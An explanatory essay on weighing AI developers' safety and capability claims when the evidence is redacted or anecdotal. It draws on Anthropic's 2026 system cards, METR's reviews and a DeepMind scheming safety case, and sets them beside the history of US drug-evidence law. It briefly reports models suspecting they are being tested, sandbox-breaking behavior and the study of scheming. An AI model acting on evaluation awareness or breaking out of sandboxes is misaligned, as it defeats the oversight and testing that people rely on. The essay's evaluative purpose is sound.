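# Judging AI safety and capability claims when the methods are secret or the support is anecdotal

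## What the claims are and why their evidence is hard to see

AI companies make public claims about what their systems can do and how dangerous they are. They run most of the tests behind these claims themselves and choose how much to disclose. Outsiders therefore often get a conclusion without the test questions, procedure or full results, or get praise from customers and partners instead of a test. Regulators, buyers, journalists and citizens still have to decide how much weight to give the claims. Medicine, advertising law and several engineering fields faced the same problem long before AI did.

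A case from September 2026 illustrates most of the problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. It also published a system card, which is a developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards (some companies call it a model card or model report). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's danger threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. It quantifies the speed-up as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to its August risk report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

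On replacement, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily use of the model before release. It collected cases in which the model fell short of a skilled researcher, but described them in general terms without quoting any. On acceleration, it used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number, along with internal measures of how fast research was moving. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index, on roughly the same trend as other recent models. For the internal measures, the card refers readers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic redacted many of them as sensitive in the public version.

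Findings from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic's judgment. But METR worked mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, all provided by Anthropic. It added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

In November METR reported much more, having spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and read both the public and private versions of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian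 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Days later Anthropic released the next model, version 5.2, and again placed it below the threshold. The next day it updated the filing for its planned share sale. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

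The September judgment may still have been correct. METR's estimate included unreleased models, at least one of which was still in training when the card came out, and Anthropic had warned in the card that its indicators lag. But because of the redactions, nobody outside could tell whether the company was far below the threshold or just below it, and METR's remark about the public report suggests it was closer than the published text implied. Even in November, the public had to take METR's word for a good deal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

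### Claims, testimonials and undisclosed methods

A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system can do something, or does it at a stated level. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Help Net Security's article on the same launch, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), includes a claim with a stated level, that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for another Claude model, Opus 5.5.

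A *safety claim* is a statement that a system's risk is below some level, or that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic made both kinds of claim at that launch. It rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low and said the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones.

A *testimonial* is a person's or organization's report of its own experience, offered as support for a claim. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic also passed on an unnamed security firm's report that every other leading model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. This report also involves an *undisclosed method*, a test whose tasks, procedure, scoring or selection of results the reader cannot see. Because the firm is unnamed, readers can't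 ask it which rival models it tested, on what code, or how many bugs the fraction is based on.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive claims (the model scores X on this benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release), and argues that in AI, more consequential claims come with less evidence. An ordinary image-recognition result comes with code, the model and a fixed test set, while a summary of expert attempts to misuse a model often comes as prose with no protocol. The article is a position paper, written to persuade a large machine-learning conference to change its rules. The pattern is also not uniform. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic described its biology tests at length but withheld much of its evidence on research speed, though both bear on catastrophic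 risk.

### How an evaluation works

A developer makes choices at every stage of an AI evaluation, from the set of tasks to the conclusion. One of the biology tests in the Mythos 5.1 card is a good example. Anthropic ran it with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics to help decide whether the model could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The task concerns the shell of AAV, a small virus that gene therapists use as a carrier.

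| Stage | In the virus-shell test | What a developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Predict which short insertions into the shell still let the virus package its genome | The questions, and whether similar ones were in the training data |
| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5.1 | Which version took the test, and with what safeguards |
| Elicitation | One graphics processor, no internet, 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens (units of text), eight attempts per condition | The prompts, the budget, the number of attempts |
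| Scoring | Predictions against laboratory measurements | The answer key, the graders' instructions, the weaker runs |
| Threshold | Beat a simple use of ESM-2, an existing protein model, by reasoning alone | Why the line is where it is, and whether it has moved |
| Conclusion | The model beat the line, and Anthropic still judged it below the weapons threshold | How this result weighed against the others |

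The score is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working insertion above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model that refuses a dangerous question gets the same mark as one that does not know the answer. If a company reports a low score on weapons questions without saying which version of the model it tested, the reader cannot tell which of the two happened. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and some also keep a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot so that refusals would not lower them.

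*Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Changing it can change how models rank. When Anthropic changed the set-up of a virology quiz so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic regards these differences as too small to mean anything, which is probably right, but someone who saw only one pair of scores couldn't have known that.

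Scoring is much harder when it relies on people's judgment than when a laboratory has measured the right answer. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model would help someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Two of the chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, a split that an average alone would have hidden.

The thresholds used in safety claims can also change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" a dangerous group, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new standard. Because Anthropic published the change,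 a careful reader can take into account that "below the threshold" meant something different after the rewrite.

The last step is a matter of judgment. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark in the virus-shell test and in two long virology tasks (0.81 and 0.87, where 0.80 counts as notable). Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold, mainly because experts who worked with it found few new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. That reasoning may well be sound, but readers can assess it only because Anthropic reported the passes as well as the failings. A developer that reported selectively could have left the passes out.

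Most of this information reaches the public through system cards, if it reaches the public at all. The Mythos 5.1 card has more than 200 pages and covers topics ranging from weapons to the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. It also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together, on a separate schedule, and the argument in a new model's card is mostly about what has changed since the last report. A single sentence in a card can therefore depend on a series of earlier documents, any of which may contain redactions. No common rule determines what a card must include, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that details of how a developer reached its results can be scant.

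### Why developers keep evidence back

Developers have four main reasons for secrecy, and a remedy that suits one can be useless or harmful for another.

Some evidence is a trade secret. One of Anthropic's internal tests gives a model the company's code, logs and staff messages as they stood at a past moment, and asks it to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. No company would publish the material for such a test. But the harm would come from competitors seeing it, so the company can show it to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised the unredacted text to some external reviewers and said it would ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

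Other evidence is itself hazardous. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and a full record of successful answers would help an attacker. Details of safeguards can also be hazardous, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives the risk of telling threat actors too much about the company's protections as one reason for redaction. An ordinary confidentiality agreement is weak protection, since one leak could do lasting harm. This material needs vetted reviewers and secure handling, but the method and the result can be made public without the answers.

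Developers often cite commercial sensitivity and safety together. After METR's November report, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. McCandlish wrote that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both may be true, but the safety argument also protects the business, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed to a given redaction. It would help if developers stated the reason for each one.

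A more technical reason for secrecy is that published test questions can end up in later models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. This secrecy only has to last as long as the test is in use. A developer can publish the procedure and some sample questions immediately, leave the rest with a third party, and release everything when it retires the test.

Embarrassment is another motive for redaction, though no company lists it among its grounds. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's August 2026 report contains a redacted incident, and outsiders can't tell whether the missing lines would help an attacker or only make the company look bad. It would be wrong to assume the worst, since METR (2025) read an earlier Anthropic risk report without its redactions and found them justified on balance. Reviewers with access often find that the evidence is weak. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's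 February argument that the risk from automated research was very low and found, among other faults, that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but said it would likely have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Confidentiality does not address the motive to hide embarrassing material. The remedy is for someone other than the company to check, or decide, what it may redact.

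### Who relies on the claims

Regulators use developers' evidence because they have little of their own. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models responsible for evaluating them. Buyers choosing a system for a hospital or a bank often rely on benchmark scores and other customers' praise, although they can at least run a trial. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns that companies test models on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning", and that these claims already influence regulation, investment and the use of AI in critical systems. Investors were reading such claims closely by November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial share sale ever. The general public has the least evidence to go on because it cannot demand documents or run serious tests, yet it bears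 part of the risk.

This problem became pressing in 2026 for several reasons. AI systems from more than one company acted in ways their developers had not expected, and the tests that might have reassured people were becoming less useful. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tests, so the company stopped using them for its threshold decision and relied on staff experience and internal data, which are much harder to publish. Models had also become better at noticing tests. Anthropic found that the 5.2 models said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude models did, and said this made their behavior in real use harder to predict. Meanwhile, the United States government left safety largely to the companies. At a meeting with President Trump, company leaders signed a voluntary pledge that included working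 with outside evaluators.

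## How medicine stopped accepting secret formulas and testimonials

Americans once bought medicine on the same kind of evidence. In 1900 the makers of patent medicines, few of which were actually patented, kept their recipes secret and advertised with letters from grateful customers. Many of the letters were probably sincere, but people often recover without treatment, so a customer who felt better after taking a tonic couldn't know whether the tonic was the reason. The United States took more than half a century to replace this evidence with controlled trials whose results a regulator checks before a drug goes on sale.

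### From honest labels to proof of effect

The American Medical Association, the main organization of US doctors, acted first, setting up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905 to review drugs. The council refused products whose composition was secret, though it had no legal power over sellers. A published recipe doesn't show that a medicine works, but nobody else can test the same medicine without one.

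Congress followed with the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which made it a crime to ship misbranded drugs between states. Labels had to state the amounts of alcohol, morphine, cocaine and certain other substances, and could not be "false or misleading in any particular". Officials took this rule to cover false promises of a cure. They prosecuted the seller of Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, a set of tablets and tonics. One label promised "splendid results" against cancer, and the packages carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act".

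The seller won in the U.S. Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority in *United States v. Johnson* (1911) that the Act covered only false statements about a medicine's identity, possibly including its strength and purity. He thought Congress was unlikely to have set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart". The defense had argued that a promise of benefit is a forecast, and therefore an opinion. The government had answered that cure-all claims were quackery and easy to prove false.

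Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed false and fraudulent claims of cure. The word "fraudulent" weakened the law because prosecutors had to show that the seller meant to deceive, and a seller with many letters from grateful customers could plausibly claim to believe in the product.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 began requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, but they did not have to prove that it worked. A company could start selling if the agency did not object within a fixed period. The U.S. Supreme Court described this process in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). By 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications through, and a typical one filled about 30 volumes.

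In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster drew attention to drug law, Congress required companies to get the FDA's positive approval for new drugs. To get it, a company had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective for its intended use. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The standard also applied to drugs already on sale, whose makers got two years to produce the evidence.

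The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review those older drugs, and its expert panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 products. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and judged only 434 drugs effective for every use their makers claimed. Some of the other drugs may well have worked, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that a drug is ineffective. Still, doctors had been prescribing these products for years, and their collective experience had not separated the supported claims from the unsupported ones.

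### What an adequate study contains

The 1962 standard depends on what counts as an adequate and well-controlled study, which the FDA defined in regulations that took their lasting form in 1970. A later version, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), is section 314.126 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Such studies are meant to separate a drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation", none of which a customer's letter can rule out.

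Researchers begin with a protocol, a written plan that states the study's objective and methods of analysis. Their final report must describe the analysis they actually used. Anyone with both documents can see whether the researchers changed the analysis after looking at the results.

The study also needs a control, meaning something to compare the drug with. This can be a placebo (an inactive copy), a different dose, no treatment, a drug already proven to work, or the records of earlier patients. Earlier records are for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality, or drugs whose effect is as obvious as general anesthesia.

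If a new drug does as well as a proven one in a trial, both may have worked or both may have failed, so the researchers have to assess whether their trial could have detected a difference. A low score on a test of dangerous AI capabilities is ambiguous in the same way, so a developer that reports one should also report some evidence that a capable model would have scored higher.

The researchers must also make sure that the patients in the study have the disease. They have to keep the groups comparable in age, sex, severity of illness and other treatment, ordinarily by assigning patients at random. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might give it to the healthier patients and then credit the drug with the difference in results.

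Patients who know they got the real drug may report feeling better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may see improvement that isn't there. Researchers must limit bias among patients, observers and the people who analyze the data, usually by blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. They also need a well-defined and reliable measure of response, so that nobody can decide afterwards what counts as improvement.

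In the analysis, the researchers check whether the groups were comparable. They also account for any early looks at the data, because a team that checks repeatedly and stops when the results are favorable will falsely declare success more often than its calculated error rate implies.

The FDA can waive any of these elements for a particular study. A company that asks for a waiver must identify the element, explain why it doesn't reasonably apply and describe what the researchers did instead. This is a sensible way to handle exceptions. AI developers often have good reasons to depart from an ideal test, but readers can judge those reasons only if the developers state them.

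The FDA does not accept studies without proper controls as the sole basis for approval, though they can corroborate better studies and provide useful information about safety. It gives no weight to "isolated case reports, random experience, and reports lacking the details which permit scientific evaluation". Under the last item, the FDA ignores even an excellent experiment if the report leaves out how the researchers did it. That rule alone would exclude the bug-finding comparison that Anthropic relayed from an unnamed security firm when it launched Mythos 5.2.

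### Doctors' impressions in court

Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold a drug called Lutrexin for painful periods, premature labor and threatened miscarriage. When the company first applied, the FDA told it that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but allowed the drug to be sold because the 1938 Act let the agency consider only safety. After 1962 the company had to defend those claims. It sent the reviewers a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter.

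The expert panel was not persuaded, and neither was the FDA's commissioner, even after Hynson sent more material. The commissioner announced a plan to withdraw approval and offered the company a hearing. Before the hearing, the company sued, arguing that the drug was exempt from the new standard or had enough evidence to meet it. While that suit was pending, the FDA limited hearings to companies that could offer at least some evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. The commissioner then ruled that Hynson had none, refused it a hearing and withdrew approval. An appeals court held that the company was entitled to a hearing, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

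In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's standards, including the exclusion of anecdotes about doctors who believed in a drug. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the hearings behind the 1962 law showed concern that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Even an honest, skilled doctor sees a limited number of patients, knows what each one is taking, and rarely learns how they would have fared without it.

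The company also argued that Lutrexin fell under the law's exemption for drugs that qualified experts generally recognized as safe and effective, and it offered doctors' testimony and the existing literature to show this recognition. The Court held that general recognition itself requires at least substantial evidence. Otherwise a company could have avoided trials by collecting enough favorable opinions. In 1977 the FDA's commissioner applied the same test to Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy related to a substance in fruit kernels, and found no adequate studies supporting it.

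The Court agreed that the FDA may refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly falls short, but most of the justices thought Hynson had submitted enough to deserve one. They also distinguished precise requirements from those that call for judgment. Anyone can see whether a study report contains a summary of its methods of analysis, but it is harder to decide whether the researchers chose "suitable" patients, and a company may be entitled to argue its side.

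The standard is awkward to apply to Anthropic's reliance on its staff's daily use of Mythos 5.1. Under the drug rules, the staff's impressions would count as clinical impression, which can support a claim but isn't enough alone. But Anthropic was arguing that the model lacked an ability, and experienced users who keep running into failures do learn something about that. Their impressions would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had set the tasks and the criteria for success beforehand and published the failures in detail.

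### The trials nobody published

Even well-designed trials can mislead if the public sees only the successful ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the usual name for this, the "file drawer problem", to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in 1979. Researchers often accept a 5% chance that a trial will give a positive result when the treatment does nothing. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals publish only the 5% of studies that are false positives, and the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers. The published literature would then be wrong even if every article in it were honest.

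Nobody can measure selective publication from published articles alone, because the unpublished trials are missing from them. The FDA's files could help fill this gap because companies had to register with the agency the trials they meant to use in support of an application, specify their methods in advance and then report the results by those methods. Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues (2008) checked the journals against those files in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*.

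The team collected the FDA's reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients. To find a journal article matching each trial, it searched databases and reference lists, then contacted the manufacturer, and finally sent a certified letter with a deadline for reply. It then compared the FDA's verdict on the outcome the company had specified in advance with the result the article presented most prominently.

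| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 published trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Unpublished trials explain only part of the gap. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict, the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit, and the writers presented a more favorable result instead. Nine of those articles left out the planned outcome.

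Turner and colleagues also measured how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. The effect size (the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the pooled standard deviation) was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data, an inflation of about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs did beat placebo overall, though modestly, so the FDA's approvals still look reasonable. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had failed to submit the negative trials or the editors had turned them down.

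The remedy is to announce trials before their results are known. Medical journal editors began to require public registration in 2005, and a 2007 law made companies report results as well. Outsiders can now ask about a registered trial whose results never appear, and they can see whether a trial's main outcome changed between the register and the article.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for four newer antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 were reported accurately in journals. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were reported accurately, compared with 11% of the non-positive trials of the older drugs. The published effect size was inflated by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

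This is encouraging, but the sample is small and some of the newer trials predate the rules. Of the seven trials of the drug vilazodone, the two positive ones have registry numbers and were published in journals, while the five negative ones have neither. Registration also doesn't guarantee accurate reporting. Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had registry numbers, but the published account of them still conflicted with the FDA's verdict.

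AI evaluation has no comparable general register of planned tests. A developer can run many tests, or repeat one test many times with different prompts, and report only the ones that support its argument. Outsiders don't have the complete list, so they can't work out the equivalent of the 94% and the 51%.

### What the regulator sees and the public does not

Drug companies also have trade secrets, which the law protects. In the United States, the FDA sees nearly everything, while the public sees much less. A company's application includes raw data, which FDA statisticians use to run their own analyses. If the FDA proposes to refuse or withdraw approval, its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4* requires a company that wants a hearing to submit its studies with "all protocols and underlying raw data".

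After approving a drug, the FDA publishes its own medical and statistical reviews. Readers get the regulator's account of the trials but not the patient-level data or the manufacturing secrets. The FDA has not always published these reviews automatically. For eight of the antidepressants in the 2008 study, the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through the Freedom of Information Act.

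When the FDA turned down an application, it used to explain its reasons in a private letter to the company, which could then describe the decision to investors and patients in its own words. In 2025 the agency began to publish these letters, after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Outsiders can now read about the faults that a company has the least reason to advertise.

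Confidentiality is tolerable under this system because the FDA sees the full evidence and can refuse the product, and because outsiders can later check some of its work. Like the FDA, METR saw material that the public did not when it had access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026. But METR could not stop a release, and Anthropic had a say in what METR could publish. A company that cites medicine as a precedent for keeping its evidence confidential should also accept a reviewer that can refuse its product, and let outsiders later check some of that reviewer's work.

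### One trial or two

The 1962 law uses the plural "investigations", and for decades the FDA normally expected two good trials. Congress later allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In 2026 the FDA moved to make that exception the usual route. Eyes On Eyecare's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026) reported in February that the agency wanted to end manufacturers' confusion about when one trial would be enough, and thought other kinds of evidence could now provide the same reassurance as a second trial.

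FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from June, explains how this would work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also describes it as a shift away from the old default of two trials. The draft is not binding, and the legal standard of substantial evidence stays the same.

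A company would have two main options. It could combine one adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from good trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. Without such evidence, it could rely on a single highly persuasive trial and its own early-stage research. Such a trial would typically enroll a broad range of patients at several sites, measure a serious outcome such as death or irreversible harm, lose track of few patients, and produce consistent results across subgroups and secondary measures.

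Whether one trial is enough depends partly on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial passes a working drug 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time. Then 90 working drugs and about 23 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If each drug has to pass two independent trials, 81 working drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one useless drug. But if half of the candidates work, fewer than 3% of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. The FDA makes the same point in the draft, and says it may demand a stricter statistical threshold when a drug is unlikely to work.

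The FDA notes that two identical trials can share a hidden bias, and that positive results from two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. Similarly, ten AI benchmarks that all reward the same memorized answers provide little more evidence than one.

### Costs, shortcuts and changing software

Good trials are expensive and slow, and patients may die while they wait for a drug that works. The FDA accepts more uncertainty about drugs for life-threatening diseases, especially when no good alternative exists, and many patients have told the agency that they prefer earlier access. The case for earlier access is strong when the people who accept the uncertainty also bear most of the risk. It is weaker for an AI system that could help someone make a weapon, because the potential victims may never have used the system or agreed to the risk.

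Accelerated approval is the best-known shortcut. It lets a company get a drug approved using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit but is not itself a benefit that patients feel. The measurement can improve while patients do no better. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A later trial found no benefit, yet the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

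A benchmark score is often a surrogate too. People care whether a model can do a researcher's job or help an attacker, and the score is useful only as far as it predicts those things. Drug companies have to justify a surrogate with scientific evidence of that link, and it would be reasonable to ask the same of AI developers.

Safety is harder to establish than effectiveness, even for drugs. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to show a drug works may still be too small or too short to show it is safe. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. Many AI safety claims concern events that should be far rarer than that, including some caused by attackers who keep trying until something works.

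The biggest difference is that a drug stays the same. The FDA requires the drug in a trial to be standardized in identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise the results would not apply to the product that pharmacies sell. AI developers can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards in a day, and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with 5.2 within about two months. By the time a year-long trial ended, the system it tested would often be out of use. Software can also perform differently from one site to another, as hospitals learned from a model meant to warn of sepsis. Unlike drugs, recent AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

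A company that wants to sell an approved drug in a new dose or form can sometimes rely on the original trials if it shows that the body absorbs and processes the new version in a similar way. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a medical device that contains AI. An AI developer could likewise rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, and automated tests are far cheaper to repeat than clinical trials. The difficulty is knowing which tests to rerun. Pharmacologists can compare blood levels to judge whether two versions of a pill are nearly equivalent, but AI researchers don't yet have a measure that works as well for two versions of a model.

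## Stating the claim and setting the burden of proof

Drug law requires a company to specify a use, a dose and a measure of response before anyone judges its evidence. Claims about AI are usually looser, so the reader must first rewrite them so that some possible result would show them to be false. A rewritten claim specifies the model version, the task, the conditions, the comparison, the threshold and the date. If the company has left one out, the reader can write down the most natural interpretation and ask the company to confirm or correct it.

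### Rewriting two vague sentences

Stanford HAI quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Developers often base such claims on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the document for three months and described the result in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

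The table rewrites both sentences. The 80% score, the dates and the six-month limit are invented.

| | "Claude has graduate-level reasoning" | "The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming" |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One named release, at a stated reasoning setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the tools, memory and filters that staff use |
| Task | Answer GPQA's 448 questions | Pursue unintended goals without detection |
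| Conditions | One attempt per question, no internet | Use by named Google teams, under stated monitoring |
| Comparison | Experts with PhDs, who get about 65% right | A skilled employee under the same monitoring |
| Threshold | At least 80% correct | No single incident causing over $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths |
| Date | Tested in June 2026 | Valid for six months, or until a model passes the stealth tests |

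The first claim no longer includes the word "reasoning." Stanford HAI finds that GPQA mostly supports the narrow claim about multiple-choice questions in three sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialized science in general, and very little to one about general reasoning. To keep the word, a company would need other evidence, such as results on logic puzzles or real graduate exams.

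DeepMind's document lacked most of the entries in the right-hand column, although the reviewers praised it as unusually explicit. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a threshold. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted to know what behavior would invalidate the claim, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine it.

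Exact wording lets people test the steps of an argument. DeepMind had assumed that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but readers can easily notice this only because the reviewers stated the threshold.

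### Scores and verdicts

The rewritten GPQA claim is descriptive, while "safe enough to release" is normative. A normative claim combines a finding with a standard, and a reader can dispute either part. Because the same number can support either kind of claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify a claim by its use. They call it normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion relies on it to argue that a developer may release a model, that the model is above or below a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. They list five common types and the material a reader would need to evaluate each.

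| Type of claim | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in a public test set | Prompts, judging procedure, model version, scoring guide |
| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers in training, test software, the original model |
| Red-team summary | Outside attackers found no weapons help above the threshold | Protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the tests |
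| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of variants of known attacks | The attacks, the written principles used in training, scoring guide, model snapshot |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

Three of the examples are plain percentages. If a company uses the 94% figure to justify a release, it also has to explain why failing to refuse the other 6% of the time is acceptable. Whether it is depends on what the model does in those cases, which the percentage doesn't measure.

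Vishwarupe and colleagues would also require a scope statement covering the system, the test environment, the components in use and the remaining uncertainty. They illustrate it with an invented weapons-safety claim based on 2,400 prompts. In the accompanying scope statement, the testers gave the model no agent tools and never measured the AI judge's error rate, so the claim covers much less than its headline suggests. Such claims are easy to word wrongly. The same example says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

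### Showing that something is there, or that it is not

One good demonstration is enough to support Anthropic's claim that its 5.2 models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If a proof checker accepts the result, the models can do it, however many earlier attempts failed, though a reader might still ask how much people helped. A claim about how often a model succeeds also requires a fair sample of attempts.

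A claim that a model cannot do something covers every prompt, tool and user, so one counterexample refutes it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats safety claims as conjectures that become credible by surviving serious attempts to refute them. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a model fails are more informative than the 99.9% that it passes. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

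A test that finds no danger is stronger evidence of safety when the testers searched hard for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The equivalent questions for AI are how skilled the testers were, what tools they had and how many attempts they made. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous ability but almost never report how often their tests detect it.

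### How far a result should change someone's mind

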